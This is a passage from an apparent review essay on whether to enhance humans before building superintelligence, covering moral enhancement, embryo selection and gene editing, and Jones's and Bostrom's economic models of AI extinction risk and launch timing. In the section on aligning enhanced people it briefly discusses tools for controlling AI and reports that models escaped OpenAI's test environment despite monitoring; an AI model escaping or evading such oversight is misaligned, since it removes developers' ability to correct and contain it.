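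Sparrow concludes that moral enhancement is too dangerous without educated citizens who respect rights, and that where such citizens exist it is most likely unnecessary. The danger is real, but moral enhancement might still be needed where institutions are good, because a well-run democracy can restrain its government and still contain ten people who would release a plague. This is a difficulty for Persson and Savulescu, since a voluntary programme would avoid the worst abuses but miss those ten people, while a compulsory one might reach them but would need the kind of power Sparrow fears.

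### Whether moral enhancement works

Persson and Savulescu's demanding 2017 standard requires a moral enhancement to strengthen someone's disposition to do what they think is right for its own sake. Swimming lessons don't meet it, though they might help a person rescue a drowning child, and neither do punishments that merely deter.

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray and that seems to promote trust, sympathy and generosity. But it may make people kinder only to their own group. Persson and Savulescu report experiments in which people who had taken it were significantly more willing to sacrifice a person of a different race to save a group than to sacrifice someone of their own race. Oxytocin may well fail the minimal test that *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) proposes: a treatment should make someone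 more likely to consider one person's welfare without making them less likely to consider another's.

Carter and Gordon cite an experiment in which propranolol, a heart drug, reduced unconscious racial bias. In another they cite, blocking the receptors that propranolol blocks made people's moral judgements less utilitarian, and philosophers disagree about whether that is an improvement. Persson and Savulescu's clearest example of a working treatment is hormonal castration, which lowers the risk that paedophiles will offend. But it weakens a harmful desire rather than strengthening altruism or the sense of justice, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone who wants to release a plague.

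Persson and Savulescu also argue that morality has a biological basis, since identical twins tend to resemble each other in their sense of justice. But a biological basis doesn't show that a drug could safely improve morality. Agar expects treatments to produce unbalanced excesses, and thinks attempts at large improvements would almost inevitably make people morally worse in some ways. Harris regards science and education as the only proven moral enhancement, and credits education, law and public disapproval with a dramatic decline in racism over the past century. Persson and Savulescu doubt that attitudes have changed so deeply, and point to the mass killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s.

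In 2008 Persson and Savulescu thought biomedical treatment could improve moral dispositions "only to a very small extent". In 2017 they described the research as still in its infancy, and in 2022 Gordon and Ragonese wrote that the science for a safe and effective treatment was still lacking. The experiments on oxytocin and propranolol did not involve would-be mass murderers, the people in whom a treatment would need a large and lasting effect.

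If cognitive enhancement had to wait for a treatment that cures malice, it might never happen. The premises about the ease of harm and the spread of dangerous knowledge are sound enough to justify putting enhanced scientists to work on vaccines and other defences first, but not withholding enhancement from everyone until such a treatment exists.

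## The proposal to enhance people before building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that governments first halt advanced AI by treaty, and that researchers use the time to raise human intelligence. Enhanced scientists would then work on alignment, with the aim of eventually building superintelligence safely. They give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

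Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but not by today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds good. Alchemists had the same difficulty and kept believing they were about to make gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but there may be no second attempt with superintelligence. Some AI researchers hope to have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to do so would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would rather give the problem to enhanced people "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice their own biases and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

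The proposal's weak point is the assumption that cleverer people will have good judgement. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, but he also spent about the last 30 years of his life on a unified field theory that never succeeded. So even the best human example doesn't show that overconfidence disappears as ability rises. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want humanity to also explore other routes that don't rely on AI.

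Enhancement might also help even if alignment stayed unsolved. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for collaborators from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that smarter people could design better treaties and institutions. It also suggests they could speed up medicine, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence for its cures.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) makes a shorter argument, called a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably lower the risk. Critics can reject the first premise, since a less intelligent humanity might never have invented nuclear weapons or AI. The test also doesn't account for how fast intelligence rises or who is enhanced. It fairly challenges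 people who assume that the present level is best, but it can't show that the benefit is large enough to base a plan on.

### Whether smarter people would be safer than smarter machines

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, humans come "pre-aligned". Even the smartest people have the same kind of brain and the same basic social motives as everyone else, and others can usually follow their reasoning. People also have some ability to tell who is kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

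In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Millidge (2025) disagrees and thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. People are known to be selfish, clever sociopaths can plan elaborate betrayals, and power tends to corrupt. Developers can pause an AI, restore an earlier version, test copies of it, read some of its reasoning and retrain it, but they can do none of this to a person. Aligning one model also aligns every copy of it, whereas each enhanced person would have to be aligned separately. If engineers control only the genome, they need to know how genes affect character, and each experiment would involve a child and take about 20 years.

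Millidge imagines a much larger programme than Yudkowsky and Soares do, one that produces people with IQs in the 300s for perhaps $100,000 each. A trillion dollars a year, roughly what companies spend on AI data centres, would then pay for ten million of them annually, and everyone else would soon depend on their decisions. His objection is much weaker against a group of modestly enhanced researchers, who couldn't copy themselves and would need food, sleep and other people's cooperation. The tools for controlling AI also matter only if they work, and models escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July even though OpenAI could pause and monitor them.

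But a small enhancement might not be enough to solve alignment. There would then be pressure to enhance people further, and the argument from similarity weakens with each step. Nobody has observed whether ordinary human motives survive in a mind far more intelligent than von Neumann's. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, another session of the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one reader rewrote I. J. Good's passage with "person" in place of "machine". The rewritten passage still depends on Good's condition that the new mind be docile.

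Selecting for kindness is also harder than it sounds if the enhancement happens before birth. An institution can reject an unkind applicant at 25, but that person is still enhanced and can work for someone else.

### How much embryo selection can achieve

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score. This lets the parents choose among children they could have had anyway, without changing any genes.

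The predicted IQs of a couple's embryos form a bell curve around the average for that couple. The expected gain from implanting the best of *n* embryos, compared with a random one, is

gain = *σ* × *e*(*n*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, and *e*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws lies above the mean on average. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2014 paper used 7.5 IQ points for *σ*, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports. For ten embryos *e*(*n*) is 1.54, so the gain is 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay in favour of genetic enhancement, gives figures only about half as large.

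| Embryos | *e*(*n*) | Gain if *σ* is 7.5 | Gain in *How to Make Superbabies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 10.5 points |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10, because the further above average an embryo is, the rarer it is. Going from 100 to 200 adds only one more point, according to *How to Make Superbabies*.

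The two columns of gains differ because they assume predictors of different quality. On the usual assumption that siblings show half the genetic variation of the whole population, a *σ* of 7.5 requires a predictor that captures half of all variation in IQ. The lower figures correspond to a *σ* of about 4 and a predictor that captures about 14%. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, also uses 14% and arrives at the same gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Enthusiasts and sceptics largely agree on the size of the gain but disagree about whether it matters. A couple might not notice 6 points in one child, since siblings' IQs normally spread around the family average with a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children*. The gain matters more across a whole population, where such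 differences average out.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses figures from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points with the best genetic score then available, with a ceiling of 9 points for scores of that type. But IVF typically yields only about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. After allowing for such losses, the same analysis estimated that real patients would gain less than one point. Scores have since improved, and choosing among five embryos would now add between 4 and 5 points before any losses.

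At least two start-ups, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, now sell embryo screening. Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. This is probably the gap between the highest and the lowest. If so, choosing the highest instead of a random embryo would gain half of that, or about 7 points, which is close to the other estimates.

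Buyers should ask how a company has tested its score. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that the relevant test is whether the score predicts which of two siblings will do better. A score can predict well across a population partly because it picks out groups that do better for social reasons, which doesn't help in choosing between sibling embryos.

Six IQ points won't turn a typical couple's child into a von Neumann, but small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. If a whole generation gained 6 points and its spread stayed the same, people with IQs above 160 would be about five times as common, rising from 1 in 32,000 to roughly 1 in 6,300. If only 1% of births involved selection, though, their number would rise by only about 4%. Test scores also rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, as *SRG 4* notes, without an obvious increase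 in genius, perhaps because the tests measured something narrower. Ordinary embryo selection is therefore too weak for what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Stronger methods

Iterated embryo selection repeats the selection of embryos over several generations in the laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom thought stem cells from the chosen embryos might become mature eggs and sperm within six months. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would then take about two and a half years and could add nearly 60 points at a *σ* of 7.5, though the real gain would be smaller because selection would use up the variation. Laboratories would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Japanese researchers produced healthy, fertile mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016, but Millidge wrote in late 2025 that nobody had yet done this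 in humans.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. *How to Make Superbabies* likens selection to flipping coins and hoping for heads, and editing to turning over the tails. But editing requires much better knowledge of which variants affect the brain. A variant can be useful in a score only because people tend to inherit it along with the one that has the effect, and changing it would then do nothing. Each correct edit adds very little, so a large gain would take a great many. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere or altering only some of the embryo's cells.

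Embryo editing is far from routine use. The only reported births from edited embryos came to light in 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to make them immune to HIV. *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* (de Araujo, 2020) classes this as an enhancement, because washing the father's sperm would have been enough to prevent infection. Other scientists condemned the experiment, mainly because the technique wasn't safe for the girls or their descendants. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019.

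In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The countries best placed to try it already restrict it by law. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. In the United States, Congress passed a budget provision in 2015, and has repeatedly renewed it, that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. Embryo selection faces no comparable American ban, which is one reason it reached the market first.

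Methods that work on adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up. *If Anyone Builds It* lists a 2023 analysis in which Denecke and Korpan argue that adults might significantly raise their intelligence by editing genes in their own brains. The editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells and make many changes in each without harming it. Some genes may also act mainly while the brain is developing, in which case editing them in an adult would come too late.

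Brain implants already help some paralysed patients communicate and control robot arms, but restoring a lost ability is easier than improving a healthy brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would produce superintelligence, and *SRG 4* summarises his reasons. Surgery is risky, the eyes already take in information very quickly, and the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. Someone who wants fast arithmetic or perfect recall can use a computer without an operation. People also could not simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

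### The timing problem

An embryo that parents choose in December 2026 would be born in 2027 and graduate at 22 in 2049. If the proposed moratorium on editing ran until 2035, the first legally edited children would graduate in the late 2050s. For large-scale enhancement, Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology, another 20 for the children to grow up, and a few more for them to do useful work. He estimates a total of at least 40 to 50 years. He contrasts this with AI, where people consider a ten-year forecast long.

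Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human enhancement can't outpace AI development. They say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. The plan therefore works only if the halt on AI comes first and lasts long enough for them to do so.

At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, about 2.5 billion people would die during a 40-year halt. Superintelligence wouldn't have saved all of them, and enhanced scientists might save some during the wait. The loss would still be enormous on the existing-people view, but small on the impersonal view if the risk of extinction falls a lot.

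Some supporters answer that AGI may be further off than it seems. An EA Forum *FAQ* on genetic enhancement argues that current AI mostly copies what humans have already worked out and has little ability of its own to reason about new problems. Astra's results in unfamiliar environments make this harder to believe. Even if AGI is unlikely to arrive late, enhancement research could still be worth funding as insurance, because it would be cheap compared with AI development and would have other benefits, but this doesn't justify relying on it.

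In the discussion of *New cause area*, a March 2026 proposal to fund enhancement, one critic proposes building an aligned AI first and using it to enhance people quickly and safely. This assumes that people can solve alignment without being enhanced, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. If they are wrong, the critic's order is clearly better.

Millidge adds that the neuroscience for understanding and guiding enhanced minds might also show how to build AGI or copy a brain into a computer. A halt lasting decades would then have to restrict more and more knowledge, including some of the research needed for enhancement itself.

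### Consent, inequality and faster AI

Children can't consent to the genes their parents choose. De Araujo shows that this matters differently for gene editing and embryo selection. If a failed edit leaves a woman dyslexic, she can say that she would have been better off without it. A dyslexic woman whose parents selected her as an embryo can't say this, because without the selection she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. De Araujo adds that parents who could have prevented a disability but chose to leave it to chance are also responsible for the result.

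Another worry is that the plan would create people for a job. An enhanced child might prefer to become a violinist, and after decades of waiting, governments would be strongly tempted to pressure anyone who refused. A decent programme would have to produce many more enhanced people than it needed and leave them all free to do something else. That would make the plan larger and more expensive, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, it may already need many enhanced researchers.

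Wealthy families would probably benefit first. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if laboratories could offer hundreds of embryos and only current IVF patients used them, their children would dominate the next generation's elite. Parents who would rather not select embryos might feel forced to. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses screening companies of pressing families into competition from the first moments of life. Public funding would narrow the gap between rich and poor, but it could increase this pressure, because refusing a free service would look even stranger.

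Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* puts Yudkowsky and Soares in the eugenic tradition. Their proposal doesn't compel anyone to have or not to have children, which is an important difference from twentieth-century sterilisation laws. But enhancement might not stay voluntary if governments came to believe that human survival depended on it.

The most damaging objection, given the plan's purpose, is that enhanced people might build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, raised it in 2013. The work of building AGI may be easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe. Thousands of clever engineers can each improve a different part of a system, while alignment might depend on a few deep ideas that have to be developed in sequence. If so, a general rise in intelligence would speed up the dangerous work more than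 the safety work. MIRI also thought a smarter humanity might be wiser, and said it was unclear which effect would be larger.

A halt on AI development would help here, because enhanced engineers couldn't legally join the race to build AGI. But the halt could become harder to enforce. After 30 years of enhancement, many more people might be able to build AGI in secret, perhaps with fewer computers than anyone needs today, and inspectors would have to get better at detecting them.

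## Jones's model of growth against the risk of extinction

Whether AI is dangerous enough to justify a halt lasting decades depends partly on how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for its benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses standard economic tools to study this tradeoff. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, presents two small models, one about how long to run a dangerous AI and one about whether to launch it at all.

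### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g while it runs, but each year it also has a probability δ of killing everyone. A social planner, an imaginary person who decides on behalf of everyone, chooses the number of years T that the AI runs. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The AI then shuts down for good, and the survivors consume the same amount every year. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

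To find the best T, the planner asks whether to run the AI for one more year. If humanity survives, everyone gains a fraction g of their consumption in every future year, but there is a chance δ that everyone loses those years. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the expected loss is δ × v for each future year. The planner should therefore continue while δ × v is less than g, and stop when v = g/δ. Population size and the planner's discount rate don't affect the answer, because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

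American government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Jones puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of these two figures, is about 6. v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar then matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

In the main example, Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into well-being. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. So v reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's.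 At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction.

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is only 5. Since v is already 6, the planner should shut the AI off at once. This happens whenever δ is above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, so a small increase in δ can cut the time the AI runs from 40 years to zero. The result is also sensitive to v. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a higher figure for consumption, $56,000 per person, which would lower v to about 4.5. With log utility, the AI would then run for about five years even at δ = 2%.

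### Why the curvature of utility matters

Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. Log utility has γ = 1. A higher γ means a more sharply curved utility function, in which each extra dollar adds much less well-being when someone is already rich. For γ above 1,

v = *ū* × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1),

where *ū* is the most well-being that any amount of consumption can bring. For γ = 2, a starting v of 6 makes *ū* equal to 7, so v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, an increase of only 57%.

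| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

These figures are for g = 10% and δ = 1%. At δ = 2%, the AI never runs for any of the three values of γ.

The difference comes from the ceiling on well-being. With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units. Infinite wealth would add one unit, while extinction would take away six. Even if people otherwise expected no growth, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

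Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, which is some evidence that γ is too. But they warn that people's willingness to shift consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The benefits of AI could also exceed Jones's ceiling if it invented new kinds of goods. In a commentary on Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products can make life better than any amount of money could before. For example, a billionaire in 1900 couldn't buy antibiotics.

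### Wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, the choice is between launching AI permanently and never launching it. All the extinction risk comes at launch. If humanity survives, annual growth rises from 2% to either 10% or a singularity, defined here as immediate infinite consumption. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

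The cut-off is the risk at which launching and never launching have the same expected value:

cut-off = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future if AI succeeds).

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

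For γ = 2, even a singularity justifies a risk of only 7.1%. That is half the one-in-seven limit above, because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same benefit without the risk.

Longer lives justify far more risk than extra wealth does because their value diminishes less. Someone with three televisions gets little from a fourth, but a second century of life could be about as good as the first. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone justifies up to a 25% risk of losing it, and the extra wealth adds a few percentage points.

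The high cut-offs therefore depend on AGI being the only way to get those extra years. If narrow medical AI could halve the death rate with no risk of extinction, people would live longer with or without AGI, and the cut-off for AGI would fall from 29% to about 4% for γ = 2 and 10% growth. Jones's slides from August 2025 list a focus on narrow AI, such as medical research, as one possible way to reduce the risk.

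Jones also tries giving more weight to the distant future. With γ = 2, the singularity cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI does lengthen lives, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, largely because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and the cut-off is 50%. These figures depend on the value of future generations, so they don't show that people alive today should accept a 91% risk of dying.

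### How much to spend on safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that sum spread over the period comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

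However, spending is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Including an equal number of future people raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

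Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the usefulness of safety work. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. In slides from May 2026, Jones described $100 billion as easy to justify.

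The argument for spending more than now is fairly strong, because it doesn't require a high estimate of the risk or any concern for future generations. The exact amounts are much less reliable. If safety spending were five times less effective than in the main case, the best amount to spend would be zero. Nobody knows whether there are enough good projects to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. But the growth that people gave up during a pause could also count as spending on safety, just as most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost economic activity.

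### The numbers behind the results

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The second model doesn't assume a risk, but applying it requires an estimate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For γ = 2, both figures are above the 4.9% cut-off for faster growth alone but far below the 29% cut-off that includes longer lives. On those estimates, whether to launch depends mainly on how much AI would improve medicine.

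The assumption of 10% growth may be too generous, at least at first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the steps in production that people haven't yet automated, will hold back the benefits. Software makes up only about 2% of GDP, so even an infinite amount would make the country about 2% richer. Harm could come sooner, since a hacker needs to break only one important link, such as the financial system. At δ = 1%, the first model requires growth of more than 6% a year before running the AI is worthwhile, so it would not be worthwhile in early years of slow growth and real danger.

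Growiec and Prettner get much lower cut-offs than Jones. With γ = 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. But their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life has zero value. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. If we used Jones's value and kept their other assumptions, the cut-off would be about 16%. So their low cut-off comes mostly from how they value life, and bounded utility alone doesn't require it.

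### Whose risk aversion counts

A single planner has one attitude to risk, but people's attitudes differ. With γ = 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. At δ = 2%, this person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average American would want it off. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that people in poorer countries may be more willing to accept the risk because they have more to gain from extra income. The entrepreneurs who build AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few such people will decide for everyone.

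Unlike the planner, developers also compete with one another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Firms might therefore continue past the cut-off at which a planner would stop.

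Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but only extinction would leave nobody to rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that accounting for this would lower the cut-offs.

### Growth without AI and the value of waiting

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the AI is turned off. Houlden instead lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. For a planner with γ close to 1, g = 10% and δ = 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from about 31% to 14%. The change makes less difference when AI brings growth of 30% a year, because 2% growth is then a poor substitute.

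The second model leaves out waiting. If the risk is below the cut-off, launching now is better than never launching, but launching later might be better still. With γ = 2, 10% growth and half the deaths, the cut-off is 29%. If the risk today is 20%, launching now is worth about 13% more than never launching. If ten years of safety work could reduce the risk to 10%, launching after those ten years would be worth about 21% more than never launching. The ten-year wait would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 17%. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further.

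Waiting seems to do little harm in Jones's model, partly because his planner also counts people born during the delay. It does more harm if only people who already exist count, and this matters a great deal in Bostrom's model of the best launch date.

Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only planners with low risk aversion, and only if they also cared a lot about the future or got the larger reduction in risk. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. These planners benefit because they intend to run the AI for much longer than more risk-averse planners do, so they have more years at the lower risk.

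Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that the yearly risk would fall by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results suggested that a pause of any length was rarely worthwhile. In August 2025, however, Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected results include worthwhile pauses that were absent from the original ones. Houlden cautions that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it.

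Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models that research directly. A company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the same development path it would have followed without the delay. In Gan's scenario computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computers for this path instead of half, and can use many of the others for more safety work. This reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

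The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit the group's other judgements. If the true productivity is less than 57% of Gan's estimate, keeping the risk under the scenario's monthly limit would require delaying AI by more than a year. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

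## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's second model, the choice is between launching AI now and never launching it. In February 2026 Bostrom published a working paper that is mainly about when to launch. He counts only people alive now, many of whom would die during a long wait, so a delay is worthwhile only if the added safety makes up for those deaths. In many of the paper's cases the best delay is under ten years, and in some it is zero.

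### Surgery and Russian roulette

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and others have likened building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but people who decline superintelligence will still die of something else, most of them within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

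Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill them, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first.

The comparison to surgery is better than the one to Russian roulette at showing that refusing has a downside and that timing matters. But it suits a frail 90-year-old better than the average person, who has about 40 years left and would lose far more if the operation failed. A failed launch would also kill everyone, not just a patient who had agreed to the risk.

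### Whether to launch at all

The 40 years of remaining life is global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years expected after a successful launch is about 1/0.0007, the life expectancy if the yearly death rate stays at 0.07%, roughly the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without a launch whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If life after the launch is also better, the cut-off is higher. Bostrom also gives cut-offs for the case where life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60.

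| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Jones's cut-off of 29% is much lower because the AI in his model only doubles life expectancy and the planner discounts the future. With Bostrom's cut-off, as with Jones's, launching later might be even better.

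### How long to wait

Bostrom assumes that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and that safety research lowers this risk by the same fraction every year. Before the launch, each person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is m₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch, it falls to m₁ = 1/1,400.

If launching now carries a 50% risk and safety progress cuts that risk by 10% a year, waiting one year is clearly better. The wait lowers the risk to 45%, and an extra five-point chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years. But there is also a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 700 years on average. That is an expected loss of 17.5 years, or 16.5 after counting the ordinary year lived in the meantime.

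As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, while missing the launch costs more. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk reaches

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r = −ln(1 − yearly safety progress). The number of years this takes is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk is already at or below that level, it is best to launch at once.

If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, this takes about 9.4 years, during which 21% of today's population would die of ordinary causes. Even so, waiting gives an expected remaining life of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

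| Safety progress per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The first version of the paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4 in the top right cell, a slip that a reader found by rerunning the formula.)

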